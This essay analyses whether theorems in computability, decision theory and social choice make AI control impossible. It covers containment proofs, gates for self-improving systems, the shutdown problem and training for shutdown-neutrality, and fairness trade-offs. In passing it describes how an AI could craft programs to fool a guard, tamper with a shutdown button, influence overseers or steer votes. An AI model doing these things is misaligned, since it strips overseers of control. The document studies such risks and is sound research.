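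4. T can't hurt anyone, because it has no connection to the outside world. So HaltHarm harms people if T stops on I, and is harmless if T runs for ever.
5. Give HaltHarm to Harm. The answer reveals whether T stops on I.
6. This would work for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Since nothing can do that, Harm can't exist.

A cleverer version of Control doesn't help, because any guard that lets through exactly the harmless programs could itself serve as Harm. This reasoning is correct. For example, suppose T searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and stops only if it finds one, and HarmHumans() launches missiles. A program that runs T and then HarmHumans() is dangerous only if the conjecture is false, which is an open question in number theory.

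The proof doesn't depend on intelligence. HaltHarm is a few lines of code, and Harm would fail on it even if nobody ever built an AGI. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people already run billions of programs without any formal guarantee, and can't prove that opening a phone app won't set off a nuclear war. People are still confident that it won't, but Alfonseca and colleagues question whether that confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. They accept that computability theory can't answer this.

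The paper also claims that a harm checker would have to simulate R in isolation, since checking mustn't itself do harm. Its abstract gives this as the reason for the impossibility, but the claim is mistaken. People often establish what a program will do by reading it, without running or simulating it. For example, they can tell that a program with no loops and no way of calling itself will stop on every input. The proof doesn't need the claim about simulation, though, and it holds for any method of checking.

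### From harm to containment

To contain a superintelligence, people would need to guard one program, R, as the state of the world changes, rather than check all programs. To connect the two problems, Alfonseca and colleagues assume (Assumption 2) that R can simulate a universal Turing machine and that R's programming language contains at least one operation that harms people. The first part means that R can run any program in its input, as an ordinary computer could if its memory never ran out. They conclude in Corollary 3 that the containment problem is incomputable, so no single algorithm solves every instance of it.

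The assumption almost closes the gap. If R runs whatever program it receives from the world, then predicting R in every state of the world is as hard as predicting every program, even with only one R to guard. But the argument requires R to actually *run* HaltHarm, with the harmful last step connected to the real world. An AI that is able to do this may never do it. It might run unfamiliar programs only in isolation, as the proof itself does with T, or not run them at all.

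*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) also infers behaviour from ability. It uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will display undecidable behaviour, and that powerful enough models will therefore be unpredictable. This follows only in the sense that no algorithm can predict such a system on every possible input. The system may still be predictable on the inputs it meets, just as a laptop that can run practically any program is easy to predict when it is running a calculator.

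Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. Such a man can also harm people, so he meets Assumption 2 and, by their argument, must be uncontainable too. Yet prisons contain people fairly well. They do it by preventing many harmless acts along with the harmful ones, not by predicting what each prisoner would do if he were free.

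### Guards that block too much

In the paper, a machine is containable if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". A prison that also stops harmless actions therefore wouldn't count as containment. Control likewise lets a program run if and only if it is harmless. A guard that blocks every harmful program and a few harmless ones doesn't meet this definition, so the theorem doesn't rule it out.

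Such a guard could spend an hour looking for a proof that a program is harmless, and block the program if it found none. If its rules of proof were sound, it would never let a harmful program through. It would certainly block the program that launches missiles on finding a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. That program is probably harmless, but few people would need it. Programmers already work with checkers like this. The compilers for many programming languages reject any program in which they can't rule out certain errors, including some programs that would have run fine, and the programmer rewrites the code until it passes.

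The theorem implies that any guard that always gives an answer and never lets a harmful program through must block infinitely many harmless ones. People may not want any of those programs, though. How many valuable programs a cautious guard would block depends on the guard and on the work people want done.

The journal version keeps the preprint's title but moves some way towards this. The preprint's abstract calls "such containment" impossible in principle, while the journal's abstract calls "total containment" impossible. After Corollary 3, the journal version also adds that computer scientists have made progress on other incomputable problems by accepting approximate solutions, and that people would at best face an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful.

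This concession understates what a guard can achieve, since a cautious guard can err only by rejecting harmless programs and so never approve a harmful one. But a small average error rate offers little protection if a hostile AI chooses which programs to submit, because it would look for the ones that the guard gets wrong.

The proof assumes a definition of harm that a program could check against the state of the world. Nobody has such a definition, and a cautious guard needs one as much as a perfect guard does. In practice this is the harder problem, and it is a strong reason to doubt that anyone could build a good guard soon. But no theorem shows that people can't find a definition.

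### Arbitrary programs and chosen ones

After the journal version got a lot of press, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge published a reply in February 2021, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, as a web post that was not peer reviewed. The reply traces the core of the argument to Rice and objects to popular summaries that took it to show that complex AI must have unintended consequences. Rice's theorem rules out a general procedure for checking how *arbitrary* programs behave, but engineers study particular programs. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable, and researchers have even verified that an operating system does what its specification requires.

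Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of containment with busy beavers, an example that turned out to support this reply. Of all the simple abstract computers that have a given number of internal states and eventually stop when started on a blank tape, the busy beaver is the one that leaves the most symbols on the tape. No algorithm can identify it for every number of states. For five states, the record holder ran for 47,176,870 steps, and there were about forty rival machines that nobody had managed to prove would run for ever. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. The general problem is still undecidable, but people solved this case by working through its particular machines.

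The same distinction undermines the paper's conclusion that people may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived. Alfonseca and colleagues infer this from Rice's theorem, since displaying superintelligence is a property of behaviour. Playing good chess is also a property of behaviour, and no algorithm can tell, for every possible program, whether it plays good chess. People can still find out whether a particular program does by entering it in a tournament.

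The paper anticipates the point about particular programs, granting that formal verification, the mathematical checking of software, works for restricted kinds of program such as those that schedule trains. But it argues that a superintelligence can't be a restricted program, because it has powerful sensors, takes the whole state of the world as its input, and must help with problems like epidemics and climate change. CSER replies that even an AI better than people at every task they routinely face needn't run arbitrary subroutines. The problems people care about aren't arbitrary, and a sensible system would run programs that are likely to finish and to help.

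CSER is right about what is possible, but developers have not been building AI that way. AI agents already write code, call tools and propose changes to their own components, as Moser, Frolov and colleagues note in *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026). It also matters who chooses the programs. Engineers who want their software to be checkable will avoid anything like HaltHarm, but a badly aligned superintelligence might write such a program on purpose, to get past a guard whose weaknesses it had studied. The worst case would then be realistic, and only a guard that blocks any program it can't clear would be safe.

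CSER's post rebuts an argument that predicting AI is impossible in principle, but it doesn't claim that prediction will be easy in practice. It adds that programs can be complex enough to have unintended consequences, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

### Machines built to halt

If engineers can choose their programs, they can choose ones that always stop, as Melo and colleagues propose in the peer-reviewed journal *Scientific Reports*, after a preprint called *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024). Under their narrow definition, an AI is aligned if a "judge" function approves of its output for every input. The judge takes the input and the AI's output and returns true if the output is acceptable. They assume that someone has already written a judge that captures human values, and they name capturing those values as the main difficulty in practice.

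They begin by agreeing with the earlier proofs that no verifier can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, because someone could build a model that runs the verifier on its own code and then does the opposite of what the verifier reports. But they also show that engineers can build an unlimited number of systems with a proven property by starting from a few components that have it and combining them in ways that preserve it. Neural networks are an example. One layer carries out a fixed number of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, so it always finishes. A stack of finitely many layers therefore always finishes too, and nobody needs to test whether it does.

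If a network always halts and takes inputs of L bits, its alignment is decidable, because a checker could run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and have the judge evaluate each result. This would take far too long in practice, because a message of only forty characters, at eight bits each, has more possible versions than there are atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues offer a faster method, which shows the network's output to the judge and substitutes a harmless reply prepared in advance if the judge rejects it. The combined system then satisfies the judge whatever the network does. Halting matters because the judge would have nothing to examine if the network never finished.

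The filter avoids Rice's theorem because the judge examines outputs and not programs. But a capable AI's output may be a program, or a plan with distant consequences. The judge would then have to predict what would happen if the program were run or the plan carried out, which brings back the problem of writing Harm. It could again reject whatever it can't confirm is safe, with the same loss of usefulness.

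Loops also threaten the guarantee. A language model keeps producing text until it produces a marker that ends its reply. Nothing ensures that it will, so developers cap the length. An agent that calls the model repeatedly can still run forever, and a judge that approves replies one at a time may miss their combined effect. The 2024 preprint suggests an overall step counter, or a hidden parameter that forces the system into a final state after a set time. It also proposes having only about 32 final states, so that a group of specialists could examine each one.

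According to the preprint, a guarantee that a system halts makes it decidable whether the system is aligned, but the system may still be misaligned. The same construction could even produce a provably misaligned system.

These proofs may not apply to real computers, because every real computer has a finite memory. A machine with M bits of memory has at most 2ᴹ possible states. If it runs for more than 2ᴹ steps without new input, it must repeat a state and will then loop forever. The halting problem is therefore decidable in principle for any real computer, but the computing resources needed are an obstacle. Melo and colleagues accept the principle but point out that the computer doing the checking would have to be much larger than the one it checked, and that people would then need an even larger one to check that.

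Finiteness doesn't remove undecidability entirely, though. In 1950 Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can take an arbitrary statement of elementary logic and decide whether it holds in every finite world. A computer can check any one finite world, but there are infinitely many to cover. A search through larger and larger worlds will eventually find a counterexample if one exists, but if the statement is true everywhere, the search never ends. So no general method can certify that a safety rule holds on every possible size of hardware.

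Trakhtenbrot's theorem sets a real limit, but like the earlier results, it limits only methods that must handle arbitrary statements. Some statements can still be proved for every finite size. For example, if each person in a finite town lends money to exactly one person, and nobody borrows from two, then everybody is a borrower. One short argument proves this for towns of every size, just as one proof shows that stacked layers always finish, however many there are. The theorem also doesn't apply to one fixed system on one finite machine, which is the case that matters most to somebody about to switch a system on.

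### Systems that rewrite themselves

A safety certificate for a system may not hold after the system changes its own code, and no algorithm can decide in general whether it will. Suppose a safe program rewrites itself as HaltHarm(T, I). The new version is safe only if T runs forever, so a checker that could always predict whether a program stays safe after a rewrite would solve the halting problem.

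The result covers arbitrary rewriting rules, so it does not show that an AI must be narrow and unchanging to stay certified. Developers could permit only certain kinds of change, or pause the system after each rewrite and check the new version before it runs. Pausing takes time, and restricting changes rules out some improvements. A system with restricted changes could still be an AGI, since people have general intelligence without being able to rewrite their brains at will.

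Having another AI do the checking doesn't obviously help either, since it brings back Yampolskiy's regress, in which each controller needs a controller of its own. But a supervisor that only checks proofs largely avoids the regress, because a proof checker doesn't need to be intelligent and can be short enough for people to inspect by hand.

Moser and colleagues study the same situation in a preprint of October 2026. They imagine an AI that proposes updates to itself, and an automatic gate, such as a set of tests or an automated reviewer, that accepts or rejects each one. Each version of the AI has a true score, which depends on everything it would do. A gate is *sound* if it accepts only updates that raise the true score, and *complete* if it accepts every update that does.

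No gate that always reaches a decision can accept every update that behaves well and reject every update that behaves badly. The proof uses an update that runs a copy of the gate on the update itself, then behaves badly if the gate accepts and well if it rejects, so the gate is wrong either way. The same limit applies to a procedure that searches through proposed updates for an improvement instead of judging them one at a time. It also applies to a gate that decides partly at random, as long as its chance of error stays below a fixed level under one half, because a gate without randomness could compute the most likely answer and give that. Keeping the gate's code secret makes such an update harder to find, but the update still exists, and an AI that sees which of its proposals succeed can gradually learn what the gate will accept.

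The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a person, because a person isn't a program that always returns an answer. Moser and colleagues present this as a lesson for designers. The lesson is modest, since people can't solve the halting problem either, but a person can contribute information that the update's author couldn't predict.

Each guarantee is easy to get without the other. A gate that rejects everything is sound, and one that accepts everything is complete. A more useful design accepts an update only if it comes with a proof that it is an improvement. Jürgen Schmidhuber described such a system, the Gödel machine, in 2003. It is sound, but Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many real improvements, so it loses some usefulness, as the cautious guard did.

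They also give conditions under which both guarantees return. The gate must judge each version by what it does within a fixed number of steps, consider a limited number of proposals, and limit the time for generating each one. A procedure can then test every proposal and pick one that improves on the present version, if there is one. The self-referring trick stops working because an update that runs the whole procedure inside itself exceeds the time limit, so it scores nothing. Evaluation in a changing environment also requires that the AI have finitely many possible actions and observations, and that the evaluator know the exact probability of every outcome. A board game can meet these conditions, but the world outside a laboratory doesn't.

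The recovered guarantee covers only the score measured within the time limit, and the true score may fall while the measured score rises. Suppose an AI can solve ten tasks, but none within the limit. Its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. An update makes it fast on one task and breaks another. The measured score rises to 1 and the true score falls to 9, so the gate accepts the update. After five such updates, none of them intended to fool the gate, the AI solves five tasks quickly and fails the other five, so both scores are 5. Moser and colleagues recommend retesting from time to time with a larger limit, which would reveal the loss.

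This last result shows that steady progress on a limited test can hide steady decline. It may be the most worrying result in this section for anyone who plans to supervise a self-improving AI, because it requires neither unlimited computers nor a contrived opponent. It also doesn't depend on undecidability. The paper describes its theorems as worst-case limits that leave room for useful gates in restricted settings, not as a case against self-improvement.

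### Full prediction as a standard of control

Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, posted on a preprint archive for the philosophy of science, uses several of these theorems in a philosophical argument that nobody could have complete control over an AGI or a superintelligence. The paper defines complete control as the ability to predict an AI's actions fully and to ensure that the AI meets safety requirements in every possible scenario.

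If controlling a system required predicting its every action, nobody would control a strong chess program, because anyone who could predict all its moves could play as well as it does. But anyone can predict that it will make only legal moves and will stop when its power is cut. Control in the ordinary sense requires predicting limits like these, which can be done reliably even when the system's exact actions can't be predicted.

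Haider also relies on Löb's theorem, a relative of Gödel's, which implies that a consistent formal system can't in general prove its own soundness. Haider's example is an AI, Deep Thought 1.0, that acts only when it can prove that the results will be good. Haider argues that it can't prove the reliability of a more powerful successor it is designing. This conflates a more capable AI with a stronger formal system. A successor may be faster and cleverer while reasoning from the same axioms or weaker ones. A stronger formal system can also often prove the soundness of a weaker one. For example, the standard axioms of set theory prove that the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent. Löb's theorem therefore makes it hard for an AI to trust a successor that reasons exactly as it does, but it doesn't stop people from using stronger principles to check either AI.

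Haider ends by recommending human oversight, monitoring and reducing risk to a manageable level. Achieving this would count as control in the ordinary sense, so the argument is best read as a case against demanding certainty.

### Which claims the proofs reach

None of these proofs establishes the existence claim, that no controllable AGI could exist, and the undecidability results count against it. Rice's theorem applies only to properties that some programs have and others lack. If no AGI were controllable, a checker that printed "no" for every AGI would always be right, so the question would be decidable. Anyone who argues that it is undecidable which AGIs are controllable must therefore accept that some of them are.

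The proofs also don't establish the verification claim, that nobody could show *any* AGI to be controllable. Turing's and Rice's theorems, the harm theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues and the gate theorem of Moser and colleagues rule out only a single automatic method that judges every case correctly. Trakhtenbrot's theorem only extends this result to methods that have to cover finite worlds of every size. Proving the verification claim would require showing that every AGI is one of the cases where verification fails, and nobody has done so. Haider's argument applies only to a version of the claim in which "controllable" means fully predictable.

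Computability theorems don't involve dates or budgets, so the proofs bear on the means claim and the forecast only through the choices developers make. If developers insist on both an AGI that may run or rewrite any code and a guard that never blocks anything harmless, no guard will satisfy them, but they can give up either demand. Alfonseca and colleagues believe that an AI restricted enough to verify would be too limited for the problems people most want it to solve. They may be right, but this is a judgement about usefulness and cost that they don't prove.

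## Theorems showing that desired properties conflict

The gate theorem of Moser and colleagues shows that no gate can be at once sound, complete and certain to reach a decision. Many other theorems likewise show that some conditions A, B and C cannot all hold, so anyone who wants A must give up B or C. Such a theorem proves that control is impossible only if control requires all three.

Mapmakers have long worked under a theorem like this. No flat map of the globe can show both every angle and every country's relative size correctly. Sailors who need correct angles use one projection, and atlases that compare countries use another. On a map of a single city, the errors are too small to see. The theorem rules out a perfect flat map of the world, but many good ones are still possible. Whether the theorems about AI are as harmless depends on which of their conditions people could do without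 and how much harm small violations would do.

### The shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. Yudkowsky was one of them. As a small test case, they studied an agent with a shutdown button. The agent maximises expected utility, which means that it scores every outcome, weights each score by the outcome's probability, and takes the action with the highest total. They wanted an agent that would:

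- shut down when someone presses the button
- not try to prevent the pressing of the button
- not try to cause the pressing of the button
- build only helpers and successors that also obey the button
- otherwise pursue its normal goal

The difficulty is deciding how much utility the agent should get for shutting down on request. Suppose, for illustration, that its normal work is worth 10 and the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. The agent can tamper with the button to change that probability to either 0.1 or 0.9, but doing so reduces the value of its work to 9.

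| Utility of shutting down on request | Leave the button alone | Tamper to prevent pressing | Tamper to cause pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **5** | **8.1** (best) | 0.9 |
| 10 | **10** (best) | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | **18.9** (best) |

Soares and colleagues proved more generally that whenever an agent can tamper in this way, a low enough payoff for shutdown will make it prevent shutdown, and a high enough payoff will make it seek shutdown. An agent that seeks shutdown but can't reach the button might do something terrible to get its programmers to press it.

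A payoff of 10 works in this example because the agent expects equally good results whether or not anyone presses the button. But if it later finds a way to make its work worth 20, a fixed payoff of 10 is too low again. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the paper, proposed a correction that adjusts the payoff automatically and so keeps the agent indifferent, though the agent still has no reason to keep the button working.

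Soares and colleagues also rejected the obvious remedy of penalising the agent for deceiving people or blocking the button. An agent that still gains from deceiving its programmers will look for ways to do so that the penalty doesn't cover. They compared this remedy to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They had no design that met all five requirements, but they called the problem open and did not claim to have proved it insoluble.

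### Thornley's theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three theorems that also cover agents that don't maximise expected utility. His agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent it from being pressed, or try to get it pressed. The first theorem assumes the first six conditions in the table below. It shows that an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, and will reliably try to get it pressed if it prefers what happens after a press. The last column gives Thornley's view of what would happen if designers dropped each condition.

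| Condition | What the agent does | If designers drop it |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is on offer | Armstrong's indifferent agents do this, with some promise, but they can still fail to be shutdownable |
| Backward Induction | It predicts its next choice and takes that into account now | It can't think even one step ahead |
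| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It cares about the results of tampering, not about tampering itself | Nobody could be confident that its dislike of tampering was general and strong enough |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | It doesn't mind if probability moves between prospects it is indifferent between | It is hard to see how this would help |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | It is hard to see how this would help |
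| Better Chances | It prefers a higher chance of whichever prospect it prefers | It can't act sensibly under uncertainty |
| Completeness | It ranks any two prospects, or counts them as exactly equal | Thornley's own proposal |
| Minimal Patience | It sometimes accepts less now for more later | It is close to useless |

The first theorem wouldn't matter if agents had no preference about the button, but the second suggests that useful agents usually will have one. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers between zero and five facts, in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer, at least between runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between finding three facts in a short run and three in a long run, it must prefer four in a long run to three in a short one, because it prefers four in a long run to three in a long run. It can therefore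 be indifferent between any given short run and at most one long run. Of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, the agent lacks a preference in at most six, and in the rest it has a reason to interfere with the button.

The third theorem concerns what the agent would pay. Suppose it would give up one fact on Monday to find two more on Friday, and would rather work on Friday than be off. It must then prefer a poorer Monday followed by a productive Friday to a full Monday followed by shutdown. The more patient the agent is, the more it will sacrifice to influence the button, yet patience is part of what makes it useful. (This theorem needs one more technical condition, that the agent cares only about how well it does at each step and when the button is pressed.)

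### Incomplete preferences

Thornley proposes dropping completeness. Someone might be unable to choose between a job as a nurse and a job as a carpenter, and still be unable to choose after the hospital adds £100 to the salary. If she had valued the two jobs exactly equally, the extra £100 would have made her prefer nursing. Instead, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

The fact-finding agent could have the same kind of gaps. It would still prefer four facts to three in runs of the same length, but would have no preference between any short run and any long one. The argument that produced thirty preferences then fails, because lacking a preference between two runs no longer means valuing them equally. Thornley calls this pattern Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST, where a trajectory is the agent's whole history up to shutdown.

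In practice, an agent can rarely choose the length of its run and can only make one length more likely. Thornley later proved that POST, together with some further conditions, makes an agent neutral, meaning that it never accepts lower scores just to shift probability between lengths. Suppose that an agent has an even chance of a short or a long run, and scores 10 in a short run and 20 in a long one. It can make a long run 90 per cent likely by interfering with the shutdown button, but the effort lowers the scores to 9 and 18. Its average score would still rise from 15 to 17.1, so an ordinary maximiser would interfere. A neutral agent would not, because it compares short runs only with short runs and long runs only with long runs, and it would score lower in both.

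These theorems don't show that incomplete preferences are the only solution, despite the title of *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025). Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson give up a different requirement in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024). They propose building an agent whose final goal is to shut down and giving it access to its own off-button. If it ever became able to escape control, it would press the button. They acknowledge Soares and colleagues' worry that an agent that wants to be off may do harm to get shut down.

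### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tried to train POST into simple agents that collected coins on a small grid. An agent counts as lacking a preference between two lengths if it chooses between them at random. To encourage this, the agent plays the same grid many times without remembering earlier rounds, and its reward for a coin shrinks if it has already chosen the same length too often. In round i, a coin of value c earns

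λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how often the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect in a run of this length. With λ at 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that has chosen the long run in all of its first four rounds has its fifth-round reward multiplied by 0.81 for another long run, and by about 1.23 for a short one. Since it can't remember what it chose, its best policy is to pick a length at random and then collect as many coins as that length allows.

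That early work used one grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others. Each grid had a button that delayed shutdown. Conventionally trained agents chose one length almost every time and scored 0 for neutrality, where an even split between two lengths scores 1. Agents trained with the new reward scored 0.75 and 0.77 under two training algorithms. They also collected 74 per cent of the coins available for the length they chose, compared with 67 and 64 per cent for conventionally trained agents. Cullen and colleagues had not expected this, and suspect that choosing at random kept the agents from memorising the training grids.

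They also gave a small language model a written choice in which it could gain by influencing a human overseer, at the cost of human oversight. The conventionally trained version chose to influence the overseer in 91 per cent of cases, and the version trained for neutrality did so in 47 per cent.

An updated account of the study, also called *Towards shutdownable agents*, describes a better test with two larger models. Each of 500 prompts offered an option that made early shutdown less likely but lowered the model's score for every length of run. The average probability that the model would choose this option fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for Qwen3-8B, and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama-3.1-8B. The share of prompts on which it was the model's most likely choice fell from 59 to 1 per cent for Qwen and from 53 to 0 per cent for Llama. Unlike these prompts, the training prompts involved no uncertainty,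 so the models had learned more than a habit of answering at random. But Llama generalised too broadly, and was reluctant to delay shutdown even when doing so would improve its score for every length of run.

The experiments show that developers can train some neutrality into small models that choose between written options. None of the models could have resisted shutdown. A 30 per cent chance of trying to resist would be far too high in an agent that was able to.

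### Objections to the proposal

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent that ignores how long it will run may waste good opportunities, and argues that the loss has no upper limit. For example, an agent might be able to collect one coin in the time it has, or a hundred if it presses a button for extra time. A conventional agent presses the button. An agent that is neutral about how long it runs presses it in half of its runs and averages about fifty coins, yet it gets the maximum score for usefulness because the experiments compare it only with the best possible run of the same length.

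Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. How much this matters depends on who decides how long a run lasts. If people decide, the agent loses little by not caring how long the run lasts, and a coding assistant on a fixed contract might do its job well. The loss would be serious for a machine that had to keep itself running far from any supervisor.

Thorstad also doubts that Thornley's conditions describe the dangerous case. When he tells his dog to drop something disgusting, the dog obeys, although it would rather eat it. An AI that cared about people could respond to a shutdown request in the same way. It might also take the request as evidence that continuing would be disastrous. Such an AI would not be indifferent to tampering with the shutdown button after someone had asked it to stop, or would at least expect tampering to turn out badly.

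This is a good reply if the agent cares about the right things. Soares and colleagues had already described an agent that doesn't. Its task is to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and it concludes that drugs will do this. The programmers' protests may teach it which drug people like best, but it would still resist being switched off. Thornley's proposal is meant as a backstop for agents like this one. But Thorstad is right that an agent can be imperfectly aligned without being willing to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning, and no theorem shows how many trained agents would be willing to.

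Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar constructed a setting in which a trained agent would probably avoid shutdown, though they didn't argue that such settings are common or involve catastrophic behaviour. The agent is in a situation unlike any in its training, where it can either shut down or move to states that it could revisit for ever. If the agent is patient enough, any set of goals that favours shutting down can be turned into one that favours avoiding it, by swapping the value of being off with the value of one of those states. With many such states, goals that favour shutdown are a small minority. But this makes shutdown unlikely only if training is equally likely to produce any of the goals that fit the training data. Thorstad objects that AI systems generalise from experience, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

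An agent that satisfies POST might also build other agents that don't. *Towards shutdownable agents* argues that exact copies would be neutral too, that building a capable non-neutral agent would be hard, and that a neutral agent wouldn't give anything up to hide the attempt. This makes the problem easier to notice but provides no guarantee against it. Instilling POST reliably may also prove as hard as aligning an agent fully. Thornley expects it to be easier, because trainers can see how long a run lasted but not whether an agent shares their values. Cullen and colleagues list this among the things they still have to test.

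### Arrow's theorem and everyone's values

So far the agent has had one set of people to obey, and those people have agreed. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about what happens when they don't. In its usual form, it concerns rules that turn the rankings of two or more people into a single group ranking of three or more options. No rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people have.
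- It always produces a complete and transitive ranking.
- If everyone prefers X to Y, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Majority voting can leave a group without a first choice. Suppose three people must tell an AI whether to work on medicine, energy or housing. Ana ranks them in that order. Ben prefers energy, then housing, then medicine, and Cleo prefers housing, then medicine, then energy. Medicine beats energy, energy beats housing, and housing beats medicine, each by two votes to one, so every option loses to another.

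Peter Eckersley applied results of this kind to AI in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019). Yampolskiy includes them in his case against controllability and quotes Eckersley's summary of Arrow's theorem, that no satisfactory election can compute a society's preferences from those of its members. Eckersley starts with population ethics, which asks how to compare futures that contain different numbers of people. Adding people whose lives are worth living seems to make a world no worse, and sharing welfare more equally seems to make it better. Repeating these two steps can turn a small, happy population into a vast one whose lives are barely worth living, which seems worse than the original. Principles that each look reasonable therefore rank the worlds in a circle, which no utility function can do.

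In his paper's subtitle, Eckersley advises against giving an AGI a utility function. This resembles Thornley's remedy for the shutdown problem. A group can avoid Arrow's result in the same way, by giving up completeness. It could rank one option above another only when everyone prefers it, and leave the pair unranked otherwise. This rule meets all of Arrow's other conditions, but it leaves most controversial questions undecided.

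Social choice theorists have found less drastic solutions. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting doesn't produce cycles if the options lie along a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Disagreements about how cautious an AI should be may roughly fit this pattern, in which case the middle voter's favourite would win. Amartya Sen argued that Arrow's rules fail because they use too little information. They take into account that Ana prefers medicine to energy, but not whether she cares more than Ben does. If people can compare one person's gains and losses with another's, rules such as maximising total welfare, or helping the worst-off first, satisfy the corresponding conditions. Such comparisons are difficult and contentious, but people make them whenever they decide who needs a hospital bed most.

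Even without these solutions, it wouldn't follow that people can't control AI. Arrow's theorem also applies to parliaments, and countries with imperfect voting systems still pass and enforce laws. The theorem is about which orders a group should give, whereas control is about whether the machine stays within the limits people set. An AI that served only Ana wouldn't need to combine different people's preferences, but it could still resist being switched off. And Ana, Ben and Cleo might all agree that any one of them should be able to stop a shared AI.

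The theorem rules out an AI that follows everyone's values by a rule that meets all of Arrow's conditions. An AI that chose the order of the votes could also determine the result while obeying every vote. If the three voters compare medicine with energy and then the winner with housing, housing wins. If they start with energy against housing, medicine wins, and if they start with housing against medicine, energy wins. People would therefore need to control the order of the votes as well as the off-switch.

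### How nearly can a system be fair?

Algorithmic fairness is a field in which researchers have measured how much a conflict theorem matters in practice. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS, a program American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend, wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk much more often than white ones. The company behind COMPAS replied that its scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score implied the same chance of reoffending in either group (*Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, 2021).

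Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, proved that a program generally can't satisfy both sides. Chouldechova's version, which *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) also presents, comes down to one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of a group who reoffend, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of those the program labels high-risk who reoffend. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the program wrongly labels high-risk, and FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom it wrongly labels low-risk. If p differs between two groups, PPV, FPR and FNR can't all be the same for both groups unless the program makes no mistakes.

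In a hypothetical example, two groups have 1,000 people each, with 500 reoffenders in the first and 200 in the second. A program labels 80 per cent of the reoffenders in each group high-risk, and in each group 80 per cent of the people it labels high-risk do reoffend. In the first group it labels 500 people, 100 of them wrongly, which is 20 per cent of the 500 who don't reoffend. In the second it labels 200 people, 40 of them wrongly, which is 5 per cent of the 800 who don't reoffend. Someone who doesn't reoffend is therefore four times as likely to get the label in the first group as in the second.

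Some fairness criteria can be satisfied together. *Maximal Fairness* (2023) examined seven common ones and found twelve compatible combinations, seven pairs and five triples, to which none of the others could be added. Someone who can say which criteria matter most may therefore be able to satisfy those fully.

Others keep all three criteria and accept small differences. Suppose 50 per cent of one group reoffends and 40 per cent of the other. If the program catches 80 per cent of reoffenders in both groups, and is right about 80 per cent of those it labels, the false positive rates are 20 and 13.3 per cent. If it instead catches 83 per cent of reoffenders in the second group and is right about 77 per cent of those it labels, that group's false positive rate rises to 16.5 per cent. Each of the three rates then differs between the groups by less than four percentage points.

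*The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) found that many models satisfy all three criteria at once to within a small margin of error, even when the groups' rates of reoffending differ moderately. *Embracing Contradiction* cites tests on 18 real datasets in which the theoretical results often overstated the practical conflict. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (2022) adjusted the outputs of existing models and also found that the trade-offs could be negligible, though it used only one type of model.

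These findings are consistent with *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017), which proved that the impossibility also holds approximately. The approximate version implies only that a program which nearly satisfies all the criteria must be nearly perfect, or must be judging groups with nearly equal rates of reoffending. How near depends on the margin allowed. In the invented groups with 500 and 200 reoffenders, the false positive rates differed by 15 points, and no adjustment of three or four points would remove that difference.

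### When relaxing a condition changes the subject

Relaxing a condition is legitimate if the weaker version still serves the original purpose. People want equal error rates so that neither group bears much more of the harm from mistakes. A difference of two percentage points mostly serves that purpose, but a difference of fifteen does not.

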